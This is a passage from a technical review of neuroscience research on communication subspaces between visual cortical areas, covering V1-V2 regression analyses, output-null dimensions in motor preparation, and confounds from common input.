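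| Average over data sets | Predicting the V1 target | Predicting V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between pairs of neurons | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Variance predicted by the V1 source | 12.9% | 15.2% |
| Predictive dimensions, one orientation | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Dimensions of target activity, one orientation | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| Predictive dimensions, all orientations | 9.7 | 5.2 |
| Dimensions of target activity, all orientations | 9.1 | 9.6 |

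In the pooled results for the V1 target, the method found nine or ten dimensions with these neurons and this much data, so the sample did not limit the V2 result to five.

A few very predictable V2 neurons could also have produced a low dimension count, if each dimension predicted one of those neurons and none predicted the rest. Semedo tested this by dropping the three best-predicted neurons from each target, since no data set had needed more than three dimensions for V2. The average count for V2 stayed at 2.20. Rescaling every neuron to the same variance did not change the results much either, so a few very active cells cannot explain them.

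The difference between 2.2 predictive dimensions and 5.0 dimensions of V2 activity may arise because some V1 activity is not reflected in V2, or because some V2 activity does not come from V1. The second explanation is probably true to some extent, because V2 has its own local circuits and receives feedback from other areas. The V1 target, by contrast, is a random sample of the same population as the source, so it shares the same local fluctuations. Showing that some V1 activity is not shared with V2 requires examining which V1 patterns predict V2 activity.

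### Which V1 patterns predict V2

Semedo did this by removing patterns from the V1 source and predicting the targets again from the remaining activity. The remaining activity was uncorrelated with the activity removed, as the strict condition described earlier requires.

Semedo removed the dimensions that predict V2 in one version of the analysis, and an equal number of the dimensions that best predict the V1 target in the other. The table gives the percentage of the original predictive performance that remained after each removal.

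| Removed from the V1 source | V2, one orientation | V1 target, one orientation | V2, all orientations | V1 target, all orientations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions that predict V2 | 0% | 31% | 0% | 18% |
| As many dimensions that predict the V1 target | 24% | 6% | 12% | 3% |

Prediction of V2 fell to zero, so the removal worked. After losing everything that could predict V2, the source still predicted the V1 target at 31% of the original level. The activity behind this remaining prediction must be shared among V1 neurons rather than private noise in single neurons. The recorded V2 neurons do not follow it, at least in any way a linear model can detect.

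Semedo concludes that the two sets of dimensions are "not aligned", but they overlap considerably. Removing the top two or so dimensions for the V1 target eliminated about three-quarters of the ability to predict V2. Most of what V2 shares with V1 therefore involves the fluctuations that V1 neurons share most strongly with each other, and a smaller part is separate from them.

Semedo next compared the predictive dimensions with V1's dominant ones, found by factor analysis, by predicting the targets from the top dominant dimension, then the top two, and so on. The predictive dimensions are expected to do somewhat better for any target, because reduced-rank regression selects them to predict that target. The dominant dimensions predicted the V1 target nearly as well as the same number of predictive dimensions did. The gap was larger for V2, where matching the performance of one, two or three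 predictive dimensions took a greater number of dominant ones.

The difference between the two gaps is more informative than the gap for V2 alone. It means that a researcher who recorded only V1 and kept its largest fluctuations would discard some of the activity relevant to V2. The overlap in the removal test suggests that they would also keep a good part of it.

### Anatomy, alignment and nonlinearity

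Semedo found a broad spread of weights across V1 neurons in the predictive dimensions, with no sign of two separate groups. This is evidence that the communication subspace is not a trivial consequence of only some V1 neurons sending fibres to V2. If the regression had relied on those few neurons, they should have had large weights and the rest weights near zero.

A simulation showed why having few projecting cells does not lead to a low number of predictive dimensions. Semedo let only 5% of 10,000 simulated source neurons project to the target, then ran the regression on 100 source neurons chosen at random. About five of those would be projecting cells, but the regression found 15.6 predictive dimensions, about as many as in the earlier simulation in which every neuron projected. Neurons that do not project can still predict the target because they fluctuate together with neurons that do.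 The simulation also did not reproduce the separation between predictive and dominant dimensions seen in the recordings. Semedo could reproduce both this separation and the low number of predictive dimensions only by giving the connection weights a low rank. This rules out the bottleneck Semedo modelled, in which the projecting cells had random weights, but a real projection could be selective in other ways.

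The difference in dimensionality could also have come from receptive field alignment. The centres of the source and target receptive fields were on average 0.17 degrees apart within V1, and 0.58 degrees apart between V1 and V2. Semedo controlled for this in two ways, and the difference remained both times. In sessions where V2 was about as well aligned as the V1 target, there were 2.6 dimensions for V2 and 4.0 for V1. When V1 targets were chosen from one corner of the electrode grid to make their alignment as poor as V2's, there were 2.1 and 3.7. Firing rates were no longer matched in this second analysis, because too few neurons were available.

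Large offsets between receptive fields did change the result. In five further sessions, the V1 and V2 receptive fields were 3.73 degrees apart on average, and V1 activity predicted only 6% of the variance in V2. A single dimension was enough in 29 of the 40 data sets, and V1's dominant dimensions predicted V2 about as well as the predictive ones did. A fluctuation spread over much of the visual cortex would produce this pattern, although the weaker prediction may also have hidden further dimensions. In the well-aligned sessions, the prediction usually needed more than one dimension and the dominant dimensions did worse, so V1 and V2 evidently share something more specific there. Semedo uses the same argument against the idea that a single rise and fall in overall activity, perhaps caused by anaesthesia, accounts for the whole subspace.

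Linear regression could also miss dimensions along which V1 affects V2 nonlinearly. If the V1–V2 relation is more nonlinear than the relation within V1, predicting V2 would appear to require fewer dimensions than it does. To look for such dimensions, Semedo and colleagues developed distance covariance analysis, which searches for source and target directions whose activity is statistically dependent, whether linearly or not. After subtracting the linear predictions from V2's activity, they found no remaining dependence with reduced-rank regression but did find one with the new method, so the relation is partly nonlinear. The dimensions involved lay inside the subspace they had already identified with the linear method.

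This answers the objection well, but not completely. Semedo reports the overlap but does not quantify it. Weak nonlinear relations are also harder to detect than linear ones in a sample of this size, so both methods could miss some that lie outside the subspace.

### Five sessions, three animals and mostly gratings

The statistical tests treat the 40 data sets as independent, but each session supplied eight of them from the same neurons, so their errors are likely to be in the same direction. This makes some of the reported p-values, such as the p < 10⁻⁸ for the difference between 2.2 and 3.5 dimensions, far too small.

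Semedo also averaged over orientations and repeated the tests on the five sessions. Every difference except the one in strength remained significant at the 0.05 level. A paired permutation test measures how often a difference as large as the observed one would appear if the labels "V1" and "V2" were randomly swapped within each session. Five sessions allow 32 combinations of swaps, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/32, or 0.031, and the test reaches it only if all five sessions differ in the same direction. The dimension counts met this requirement. The strength comparison was two-sided, so its smallest possible p-value was 2/32, or 0.0625. It could not have been significant, so the nonsignificant result is not evidence that the strengths are equal. Whether they are equal matters less here than whether V2 was harder to predict, and it was not.

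With only three animals, even perfect agreement would give a one-sided p-value of 1/8. The recordings therefore establish the difference in these monkeys, but other experiments are needed to show that it holds for macaques in general. Many of the later papers reuse the same recordings, so agreement among them tests the method more than the biology. For example, Wu and Pillow's reanalysis used one of Semedo's sessions, and *Estimating null and potent modes of feedforward communication in a computational model* used recordings with the same numbers of neurons.

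The small V2 samples are a bigger problem for the dimension counts than for the comparison between them. A typical target had 22 neurons, so neither count is likely to be close to the number of dimensions in the whole area. But both targets were equally small, and the difference between them was still growing at 400 trials, so more data might strengthen the relative claim even while raising the count for V2. The result also held for bin widths from 20 milliseconds to one second, although it was less clear for the widest bins, which leave fewer observations to fit.

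The narrow range of stimuli is a more serious limitation, since V1 may send V2 signals about textures, contours or colours that gratings hardly evoke. To address this, Semedo showed one anaesthetised monkey a 30-second natural movie 300 times while recording from 130 V1 neurons and 18 V2 units, then cut the movie into segments of between 1 and 30 seconds and analysed each separately. Predicting V2 activity consistently took fewer dimensions than that activity had, while predicting the target V1 population again took about as many dimensions as its activity had.

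The movie shows that the result does not depend on gratings. How many dimensions V1 and V2 share across the full variety of natural images is still unknown, because 30 seconds of film is a small sample and 18 units limit how many dimensions anyone could find. Semedo also subtracted the average response to each moment of the movie, so the analysis describes fluctuations around that average, not the changes in the average itself.

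### V1 and V4 in awake monkeys

Anaesthesia alters cortical activity, so Semedo also analysed recordings from two awake monkeys. They looked at a small target while a grating appeared for 200 milliseconds, then reported with an eye movement whether the grating's orientation was above or below 45 degrees. Grids of 48 electrodes recorded from V1 and from V4, which also has direct connections with V1. There were too few trials to fit each orientation separately, so Semedo subtracted the average responses and pooled the residuals across orientations.

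From 145 sessions, Semedo selected 32 in which the V1 and V4 targets had similar dimensionality and were about equally predictable. Predicting V4 took 0.66 dimensions on average, and predicting the V1 target took 1.04. The V4 average is below one because the procedure often found no predictive dimension. The targets' activity was itself very low-dimensional in these samples, at 1.48 dimensions for V4 and 1.66 for V1. In the sessions where both targets had more than two dimensions, predicting V4 took 1.04 dimensions and predicting the V1 target took 1.56.

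Semedo cut the anaesthetised V1–V2 recordings to the size of the awake ones to test whether wakefulness or sample size had reduced the effect. The number of dimensions needed fell to 1.16 for the V2 target and 1.44 for the V1 target, a difference about as small as the one in awake animals. The small samples could therefore explain why the awake result was weaker. But the awake recordings support only the relative claim that a V4 target needs somewhat fewer dimensions than a V1 target. They cannot show a subspace of several dimensions, and they had too few dimensions for a demanding test of whether some V1 activity is not shared with V4.

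### Mouse cortex

Mice have several visual areas next to V1, and researchers can record from many of them at once. In *Geometry of inter-areal interactions in mouse visual cortex*, Iyer, Siegle and colleagues (2022) analysed 19 recording sessions from awake mice, with a total of 5,686 units in six visual areas. The recordings were made with Neuropixels probes, which are thin shafts with many recording sites. The mice saw gratings flashed for 250 milliseconds in 120 combinations of orientation, stripe width and position, with about 50 repeats of each.

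Iyer and colleagues' model predicted each neuron's activity from the stimulus and from all the other recorded neurons together, in 10-millisecond bins, with a penalty that favours small weights. The weights between two areas form a table like W, and its leading patterns define a subspace of the source area. Iyer and colleagues then measured the angles between subspaces. An angle of 0 degrees means two subspaces share a direction, and 90 degrees means they are orthogonal.

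They compared the source patterns that predict neurons in the same area with those that predict neurons in another area. The angles between the two sets of patterns were larger than the angles between repeated estimates of a single between-area subspace from separate blocks of the experiment. They needed this baseline because noisy estimates of the same subspace also differ. The result held for all six areas, and reduced-rank regression gave similar results. This supports Semedo's claim that different V1 patterns are relevant inside and outside the area. It doesn't test the claim that fewer patterns are relevant outside, because the angles don't measure how many dimensions a prediction needs.

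Iyer and colleagues also found that the subspaces for two different outside targets tended to be closer to each other than either was to the within-area subspace. The exception was V1, where the difference in the first angle was not significant. They ran the same analysis on PredNet, an artificial neural network trained to predict the next frame of a video, which has connections both within and between its layers. They found no significant difference there, so the analysis does not automatically produce the pattern in any layered network.

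*Vulnerability of short-term memory in a mouse model of Alzheimer's disease* (2026) counted dimensions outside the visual areas. It studied 11 mice carrying a mutated human gene that causes amyloid plaques, and 7 control mice without it. The mice felt a touch on the left or right whiskers, waited four seconds and then licked on the matching side. Meanwhile, a microscope tracked fluorescence that rises when neurons are active, in eight regions including motor, touch and parietal cortex.

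In both groups, predicting neurons in another region took fewer dimensions than predicting neurons in the same region, as in Semedo's monkeys. But the comparison was less well controlled, because prediction was more accurate within regions than between them. In the monkeys, V2 was at least as predictable as the V1 target. Weaker relations tend to yield fewer dimensions, so part of the difference in mice could reflect weaker relations between regions.

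The comparison between the two groups of mice makes it less likely that strength alone explains the number of dimensions. Predictions were less accurate in the Alzheimer's-model mice than in the controls, both within and between regions. If accuracy alone determined this number, the model mice should have needed fewer dimensions. They needed more between regions, and the groups did not differ significantly within regions. The researchers interpret this as a more scattered transfer of information, in which each region follows a broader set of patterns in the others. The result suggests that the number of shared dimensions can vary with the condition of the cortex and is not fixed by the recording method alone.

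These researchers also removed the two dimensions of a region's activity that best predicted one target region, then predicted other regions from the remainder. Those predictions became worse too, so different targets depend on overlapping patterns. The effect was smaller in the model mice, whose regions apparently overlapped less in what they followed. Overlap between communication subspaces thus appears in both species, although they are usually drawn as separate planes.

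The widest survey of area pairs comes from a conference abstract by Karimi and Orlandi (2026), who analysed Neuropixels recordings from 54 mice. The mice either did a task in which they had to notice a change in an image, or watched a replay of the images without the task. The recordings covered six visual areas, a visual part of the thalamus called LP, and CA1, a part of the hippocampus. The accuracy of reduced-rank regression between pairs of these areas stopped improving after only a few dimensions. Activity in visual cortical areas was easier to predict than activity in LP or CA1.

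The number of animals makes this a useful addition to experiments with three monkeys or eighteen mice, and it extends the finding beyond the cortex. But the abstract does not compare prediction between areas with prediction within an area, so an early plateau could result from noise, from a few strong signals present throughout the brain, or from a selective connection.

*Dissecting the contribution of corticocortical projections to shared cortical variability* (Oude Lohuis, 2026) describes imaging of V1 and two neighbouring visual areas, PM and AL, in awake mice. Most of the variability shared across these areas was related to the animals' behaviour. When the researchers removed this component, activity in one area predicted activity in another less well. A few dimensions that track behaviour could therefore make up much of a low-dimensional subspace in a moving mouse. This explanation does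 not apply to Semedo's monkeys, which were anaesthetised.

### Recordings of thousands of neurons

All the dimension counts from monkeys come from samples of a few dozen target neurons. Larger recordings can reveal patterns that smaller ones miss. Ebrahimi, Lecoq and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent reliability in sensory cortical coding and inter-area communication*, tracked 21,570 neurons in eight cortical areas of six mice, or about 3,600 per animal, over five to seven days. The mice had to lick for a horizontal grating but not for a vertical one. To limit the effects of movement, the researchers analysed only trials in which the mice stayed nearly still.

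They looked for modes, patterns of activity that fluctuate together in several areas. Some modes carried information about the grating. About one second after the grating appeared, another mode carried information about the mouse's upcoming response to every area they examined. This mode was orthogonal to the sensory ones. The areas therefore shared several dimensions that carried different information, which a single global rise and fall in activity could not have produced. This result sets a minimum for the number of shared dimensions. Semedo also found more than one, so the two results don't conflict, and a task with two gratings and two responses probably doesn't require many.

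Yu, Stirman and colleagues (2026), in *Visual information is broadcast among cortical areas in discrete channels*, returned to correlations between pairs of neurons, but on a much larger scale. They imaged thousands of neurons across V1 and the higher visual areas of mice, yielding more than a million pairs. They describe the shared variability as organised into separate channels. A few such channels are compatible with a low-rank map, but each additional independent channel adds a dimension.

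Testing the dimension count at this scale would require more neurons and Semedo's controls, which compare a between-area target with a within-area target of the same size, activity and predictability. It would also require a much wider range of images than eight gratings. If the between-area count rose with the number of neurons and images but stayed well below the within-area count, areas would share many dimensions, while other dimensions would remain private to one area. If the two counts converged, the small subspace in the monkey recordings would be a product of limited sampling.

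## Private dimensions and what makes activity invisible downstream

When Semedo removed the V1 dimensions that predict V2, the remaining activity still predicted other V1 neurons. A regression can fail to link a V1 pattern to V2 because the pattern has no effect there, but it can also fail for other reasons. Research on movement has made the most progress in separating these reasons, because motor cortex is active before a movement begins, while the body is still.

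### Private to which target, and when

A source dimension is private with respect to a target if moving the source activity along it leaves the target's input unchanged during the period in question. For a linear readout with weights W, the condition on a dimension v is

Wᵀv = 0.

Motor researchers call such a dimension output-null when the readout is a signal leaving the area, such as a command to muscles, and they call any other dimension output-potent. A null dimension must have exactly zero effect on the readout, so a direction picked at random is nearly always potent, though sometimes only slightly. For example, if the readout sums two neurons, the direction (0.8, −0.6) is potent even though only 2% of its squared length lies along the readout weights.

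A V1 dimension can be private with respect to V2 while V4 activity still varies with it, because V1 also has direct connections with V4. This would be impossible if V1's signals could reach V4 only through V2, so finding such a dimension would be evidence of a second route.

Whether activity affects a downstream target can also depend on the period. For example, activity might have no effect on the arm while a monkey prepares to reach, then drive the arm once the reach begins. This could happen because the readout changed, making a null dimension potent, or because the activity moved from a null dimension into a potent one. In the second case, preparatory activity for three different reaches might take the values −1, 1 and 2 along the null dimension and 0 along the potent one. If the network then rotates these values into the potent dimension, the muscles receive −1, 1 and 2, even though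 the readout is unchanged.

Readouts in visual cortex seem to change over time. *Dynamic causal communication channels between neocortical areas* found that one area's influence on another shifted to different target neurons within tens of milliseconds, while the pattern of visually evoked activity within the areas stayed stable. A dimension might therefore be private in one brief window but not in the next, and averaging over a whole second would hide the change.

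The term "private" is sometimes used more narrowly. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* uses it for the subspace through which neurons within an area communicate, whereas the definition above does not require a private dimension to have any function.

### What a regression can miss

If the synapses onto the target cancel a pattern, as A's and B's did with (1, −1, 1), none of it reaches the target and no amount of data will reveal an effect. But a regression can also fail to find an effect when some of the pattern does get through.

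A pattern's effect on the target area may be too weak to detect in single neurons. Suppose that a pattern shifts each of 10,000 target neurons by 2% of that neuron's noise. Its correlation with any one neuron is 0.02. With 4,000 independent time bins, correlations between unrelated signals typically reach 0.016 by chance, so a researcher could not distinguish the effect from chance. But a cell that averaged all 10,000 neurons would receive a signal twice as large as the remaining noise if the noise were independent across neurons.

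The recording may also miss the relevant neurons. If one V2 neuron in a hundred follows a pattern, a random sample of 22 neurons, the typical size in Semedo's analysis, has an 80% chance of containing none of them. Recording the same neurons for longer wouldn't solve this problem.

A linear method can also miss a nonlinear response. If a target neuron responds to the size of a fluctuation but not its sign, source values of −1, 0 and 1 produce responses of 1, 0 and 1. The correlation is zero even though the source completely determines the response. Semedo looked for such relations and found none outside the linear subspace.

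Finally, a dimension may have strong connections to the target but look private because it never carries any activity.

| Situation | Does the pattern affect the target? | What could reveal the difference |
|---|---|---|
| The synapses cancel it | No | Producing the pattern artificially, which leaves the target unchanged |
| The effect is weak | Yes | More trials or more target neurons |
| The recipients were not recorded | Yes | Recording other neurons in the target area |
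| The response is nonlinear | Yes | A nonlinear model |
| The source never produces it | It would | Producing the pattern artificially |

### Preparing a reach without moving

The best-known evidence for cancellation comes from Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2014), in *Cortical activity in the null space*. They trained monkeys to reach to targets along straight or curved paths. On each trial the monkey saw the target but had to hold still until a go signal. During this delay, neurons in the primary motor cortex (M1) and the dorsal premotor cortex (PMd), just in front of it, changed their firing in ways that depended on the coming reach. Both areas send fibres to the spinal cord, yet muscle activity hardly changed.

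The usual explanation for why preparatory activity doesn't cause movement was that it was a weaker version of movement activity and stayed below the threshold for moving. Another idea was that inhibitory neurons acted as a gate, blocking the output until the right moment. *The roles of monkey M1 neuron classes in movement preparation and execution* found no such gate neurons in M1, although the electrodes could have missed a rare type. It suggested that no gate was necessary if preparatory activity lay in the null space of the downstream area.

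A muscle that responds to the sum of two neurons' firing rates illustrates the difference. At rest, both neurons fire 10 spikes per second, so the muscle receives 20. In a below-threshold version of the movement, both might fire at 12, which raises the input to 24. Under the null-space account, the neurons might fire at (14, 6) before a leftward reach and (6, 14) before a rightward one. Their activity differs between the two reaches, but the muscle receives 20 both times.

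To test this in the recordings, Kaufman and colleagues had to estimate the readout and then see where the preparatory activity fell:

1. They fitted a linear map from neural activity to muscle activity during movement.
2. They split the neural space into the dimensions that the map uses, which are output-potent, and those that it ignores, which are output-null.
3. They projected the preparatory activity onto both sets and compared how much it differed between reaches.

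The weights were fitted to the movement itself, so the muscles' stillness during preparation could not influence them. Most of the preparatory activity fell in the null dimensions, where changes in different neurons cancelled out in the sum that the muscles receive. If preparation had been a weaker version of movement, the activity would have fallen in the potent dimensions.

Kaufman and colleagues then repeated the analysis with PMd as the source and M1, instead of the muscles, as the target. Preparatory activity is weaker in M1 than in PMd, and cancellation between the areas largely accounted for the difference. This part of the study most resembles the V1–V2 work because both source and target are cortical populations.

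The weights are still a statistical fit that describes which neural patterns accompany muscle activity, and M1 is only one of several sources of input to the spinal cord. The result also doesn't exclude a gate that works alongside cancellation. Lebedev (2017), in a commentary also titled *Cortical activity in the null space*, called the model potentially paradigm-shifting but thought it appeared to contradict some earlier findings.

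The activity during the delay seems to prepare the reach. It does not seem to come from the delay itself, for example from the monkey's need to suppress a reach it is ready to make. *Conservation of preparatory neural events in monkey motor cortex* compared reaches after a cue with reaches that monkeys started themselves and with rapid, nearly automatic ones. Activity in the preparatory dimensions preceded activity in the movement dimensions in all three cases, though by only a few tens of milliseconds in the automatic reaches. Before self-initiated reaches, preparatory activity grew until just before the movement, when suppression should have been fading.

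Researchers have since applied the same division well beyond motor cortex. *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making* examined mice that licked in response to a stimulus. It defined movement dimensions in each brain region by their similarity to activity in the brainstem nuclei that drive licking, and described a brain-wide shift between orthogonal dimensions around the time of the action. Under this definition, "null" means unlike the licking signal, but a region far from the muscles may have many other outputs for which the same dimension is potent.

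### Measuring the weights directly

Fakharian, Shoup and colleagues (2025), in *A vector calculus for neural computation in the cerebellum*, estimated how individual Purkinje cells affect eye movement without using a fitted readout. They recorded 520 of these cells, the output neurons of the cerebellar cortex, while marmosets made saccades, which are quick eye movements from one point to another. About once a second, input from a climbing fibre briefly silences a Purkinje cell's ordinary spikes. The researchers compared saccades with the same start and target, with and without this pause. The difference in eye velocity gave the direction in which silencing the cell pulled the eyes.

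The null-space account requires that the effects of different neurons add together. When two cells fell silent during the same saccade, the eyes' deviation matched the sum of the two cells' vectors in direction and size. Fakharian and colleagues then used these vectors as weights to sum the activity of the whole population. Individual cells changed their firing for saccades in every direction, often long after the eyes had stopped. In the sum, however, the contributions perpendicular to the saccade cancelled throughout, and those along it cancelled once the saccade ended.

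The cells whose firing changed most were not necessarily the most influential. Firing changed about equally in two groups of cells, but the population signal was roughly twice as large in the group with the larger vectors, even when the calculation gave every cell's vector the same length.

This is stronger evidence than a regression, but it still depends on assumptions. Fakharian and colleagues measured each vector's direction from the eye movements, but took its length from how strongly the climbing fibre's input depended on direction. One climbing fibre also contacts about eight Purkinje cells, so each "single-cell" effect probably came from several cells. To correct for uneven sampling, the calculation assumed that the cells' directions were spread evenly around the circle. That assumption, combined with the finding that each cell fired about equally for saccades at equal angles on either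 side of its own axis, guarantees that the perpendicular contributions cancel. The cancellation after the saccade is more informative because it does not follow from symmetry alone.

### Preparatory activity that ought to move the eyes

The null-space account fails in at least one motor area. In *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, Darlington and Lisberger (2020) recorded from a part of the monkey's frontal cortex that helps control smooth pursuit, the slow eye movement that follows a moving object. Neurons there become gradually more active while the monkey looks at a stationary spot and expects it to move.

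Darlington and Lisberger fitted a linear map from the activity of 146 neurons to eye velocity during pursuit in eight directions, and applied it to the period before the target moved. The map predicted an average eye speed of 2.9 degrees per second, in nearly the same direction as the coming pursuit, although the monkey's eyes were almost still. It would have predicted no movement if the preparatory activity had been output-null.

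A second analysis compared the leading principal component of preparatory activity with that of pursuit activity. The angle between them averaged 65 degrees, so about 18% of the squared length of the preparatory direction lay along the pursuit direction. Population activity reorganised when pursuit began, but not enough to keep preparatory activity out of the potent dimensions.

They propose that this area sets the gain of the pursuit system, meaning how strongly the eyes respond to visual motion. In simplified form,

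eye velocity = gain × visual motion.

When nothing on the screen moves, the product of gain and visual motion is zero, however high the gain. To test this, the experimenters moved the spot at 5 degrees per second for 50 milliseconds at various times while the monkey waited. The same movement drove the eyes faster when it came later in the wait, as neural activity was rising. It also had a larger effect when the monkey expected a fast target than when it expected a slow one (3.0 versus 2.3 degrees per second), and the neurons' preparatory activity was also stronger when the monkey expected a fast target.

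This is another form of the nonlinear case from the table. During pursuit there is always visual motion, so a linear map can approximate the product and classifies the dimension as potent. During the wait, the same dimension has no visible effect until the spot briefly moves. The parallels between gain and firing are correlations, though, and the researchers recorded the neurons in separate sessions and combined them afterwards. The combined data can't show whether neurons cancel each other on single trials, but they can show cancellation in average rates, which the null-space account also predicts.

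Saccades involve another mechanism. Omnipause neurons in the brainstem block them completely, and the eyes jump only when these neurons stop firing. Preparatory activity can therefore have no effect because it cancels out, because it multiplies an absent signal, or because a gate is closed. Recording only the cortex and the still eyes would not be enough to distinguish these mechanisms.

### Null modes between V1 and V2

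In *Estimating null and potent modes of feedforward communication in a computational model*, Thivierge and Pilzak brought the idea back to visual cortex. They began with a model in which they could choose which activity was private. A sending network of 100 neurons projected to a receiving network of the same size. They divided the sender's activity into 100 modes, or patterns, and built connection weights that blocked any modes they chose. In effect, the weights removed the blocked patterns and then mixed the rest at random.

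In simulations that varied the share of blocked modes from 1% to 100%, with 100 runs averaged at each step, the share had no detectable relation to the average correlation between neurons in the two areas, the average connection strength or the average firing rate. A researcher who measured only these could not tell how much of the sender's activity reached the receiver. The number of blocked modes was related to how unevenly the connection strengths were distributed, which is very hard to measure in a real brain.

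Thivierge and Pilzak see this as a challenge to the view that null patterns depend on balanced excitation and inhibition, because the neurons in their model didn't have to fire in opposition for a pattern to be null. But the two accounts are closer than this suggests. If two source neurons increase their firing by the same amount and the receiver gives them weights of 1 and −1, the weights produce the cancellation, but the receiver's positive and negative inputs still balance.

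The null ratio was developed to estimate the share of null modes in recordings. It compares how strongly the sender's modes project onto the null space and onto the potent space of the fitted weights, with corrections chosen to match the true share in simulations. A value above 0.5 means that more than half the modes are null. The measure was applied to V1–V2 recordings using two random groups of 37 V1 neurons, the same number as in V2. One group was used to predict either V2 or the other V1 group. Most of the V1–V2 modes were null, whereas the V1–V1 values formed two clusters and many fell below 0.5. The potent spaces were similar in size, so the difference came from the larger null space between V1 and V2.

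This result agrees in direction with Semedo's, but the method makes the size of the null space hard to trust. Thivierge and Pilzak fitted the weights separately to each trial, using activity smoothed over 100 milliseconds. A map between two groups of 37 neurons has 1,369 weights, and a trial lasted little more than a second. The fits accounted for 96% of the variance in V2, compared with about 15% when Semedo tested predictions on held-out data, so most of what they captured was probably specific to the trial. In the simulations, the null ratio was reliable with 100 neurons and at least a second of activity but had large errors with 10 neurons, and the recorded groups of 37 fall between those sizes. The V1 and V2 groups were also matched in size but not in firing rate. Predicting a target neuron that stays silent throughout a trial requires no input, so a less active target group could make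 the null space look larger.

### What private activity might be for

Preparation has the most support, and the simulations in *When and why does motor preparation arise in recurrent neural network models* help explain why a brain would prepare at all. Schimel, Kao and Hennequin built networks that controlled a model arm reaching to eight targets and could receive input before the movement, during it or both. They then looked for the input timing that minimized a combined penalty for slow, premature or inaccurate reaches and for large or rapidly changing input. The best solution delivered some of the input before the movement began.

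*Motor Networks* by Churchland explains that this strategy needs output-null dimensions, so that early input does not move the arm, and strong internal dynamics, so that activity in those dimensions shapes what the network does next. Preparation was most pronounced where null dimensions strongly influenced later output. Such a dimension is private only over a short period, since its activity affects the muscles over the whole reach. Churchland suggests that the same arrangement could help with correcting a movement, cancelling it or linking several together.

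Activity doesn't stay in the null space automatically. In the networks of *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation*, preparatory activity briefly left the null space unless the model included a penalty for moving early, and the hand would have drifted without an additional gate. With the penalty, feedback kept the activity in the null space. A simpler scheme without feedback could not keep it there.

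Private activity might also support local computation, in which an area computes something internally and sends only the result to other areas. *Cortical sculpting of a rhythmic motor program* examined motor cortex as animals stepped over obstacles. Signals that did not resemble muscle commands were much larger than the commands themselves. The largest signal followed the approach of the obstacle and had the same amplitude whichever forelimb led. One would expect this if the cortex computes when to step before specifying which muscles to use. However, the argument rests on the signals not resembling muscle commands, and such signals could still reach another part of the brain.

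There is less evidence for a third function, suggested by Byron Yu, in which separate subspaces carry separate messages to different targets. *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating* implements a version of this in a model of rat auditory and prefrontal cortex, where some information passes between the areas and the rest stays private. But the researchers built the low-rank connections in by hand, so the model shows that the scheme can work, not that the cortex uses it. In the mouse recordings, the subspaces for different targets overlap, which so far gives the idea little support.

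Private dimensions may exist without serving a function, because a population with more neurons than output signals always has some. If 100 neurons send three signals, activity spread evenly over all 100 dimensions has 97% of its variance in the 97-dimensional null space. A large null space, or a large share of activity within it, is therefore not evidence of a function. That evidence has to come from the activity's structure or its effects.

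Brain–computer interfaces allow a clean test of whether output-null activity is structured, because the experimenter chooses the weights that turn M1 activity into cursor movement and so knows the null space exactly. When monkeys controlled a cursor this way, models that treated output-null activity as noise or unrelated input failed to predict how it varied with the cursor's direction. This structure alone doesn't show that the activity has a function. If two neurons tend to fire together for anatomical reasons, using one to move the cursor will also activate the other, and part of the resulting pattern may be null.

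Motor preparatory activity is tied to behaviour, since it depends on the coming reach and consistently precedes it. The V1 recordings came from anaesthetised monkeys, so they can't be used to test whether the private fluctuations affect perception or behaviour. Thivierge and Pilzak point out that gratings take only a few dimensions to encode, which means much of V1's capacity might have had nothing to transmit. Consistent with this, predicting V2 activity in Semedo's movie recordings took more dimensions for longer clips, which contain more varied images.

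## Whether shared activity shows signals passing between areas

In the monkey recordings, V1 activity predicts V2 activity through a few dimensions. The communication-subspace hypothesis is that V1 also sends signals to V2 through those dimensions. Inferring this from the recordings requires three assumptions that regression alone does not test: that no third source drives both areas, that the influence runs from V1 to V2 and not the reverse, and that it travels along the direct projection instead of through other areas.

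### Prediction without a connection

Suppose that a third area produces a signal z with a variance of 1. A V1 neuron's activity is x = z + e₁ and a V2 neuron's activity is y = z + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are independent noise, each with a variance of 1. The two neurons have no connection. Regressing y on x nevertheless gives

slope = Cov(x, y) / Var(x) = 1/2

R² = Cov(x, y)² / (Var(x) × Var(y)) = 1/(2 × 2) = 1/4.

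The V1 neuron explains a quarter of the V2 neuron's variance, more than the 15% that Semedo's whole V1 population explained in V2. Yet raising the V1 neuron's count x by 2 spikes would not change the V2 neuron's count y, although the slope implies an increase of 1.

Recording more neurons makes the false connection look stronger. If 100 V1 neurons each carry z plus independent noise, averaging them reduces the noise variance from 1 to 0.01. The average then explains 1/(1.01 × 2), or 49.5%, of the variance in y, which is nearly all of the 50% that comes from z.

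Common input can also reproduce the other patterns that the hypothesis predicts. If the V1 neurons also share local fluctuations that are larger than z and never leave V1, a regression from V1 to V2 still finds one predictive dimension, because z is the only signal the areas share. V1's dominant dimensions reflect the local fluctuations, so they differ from the predictive one, and every V1 dimension uncorrelated with the predictive one looks private. With two independent common signals, the regression map would typically have a rank of 2. A low rank may therefore reflect the number of inputs that the two areas share, rather than any property of the projection between them.

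In Semedo's shuffling test, V1 activity stopped predicting V2 activity when the two came from different trials. A stimulus that drives both areas in the same way on every trial can't explain this result, but a common input that varies from trial to trial could. The test therefore doesn't settle whether signals pass between the areas.

Recording z solves the problem, because adding z to the regression reduces the weight on x to zero. *Subspace communication in the hippocampal-retrosplenial axis* (2026) uses a method of this kind, partial canonical correlation analysis, which compares two regions after removing the activity that other recorded regions can explain linearly. The recordings covered four parts of the mouse hippocampus and the retrosplenial cortex, which is connected to it. But the method can't correct for unrecorded inputs, and a cortical area has many of them.

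### Which area leads

If V1 drives V2, activity in V2 should lag activity in V1 by the time spikes take to travel between them. *Feedforward and feedback interactions between visual cortical areas use different population activity patterns* (Semedo, Jasper and colleagues, 2022) looked for such delays in the five V1–V2 sessions from anaesthetised monkeys and in five V1–V4 sessions from two awake monkeys. It used canonical correlation analysis because this method treats the two areas alike, so one analysis covers both directions.

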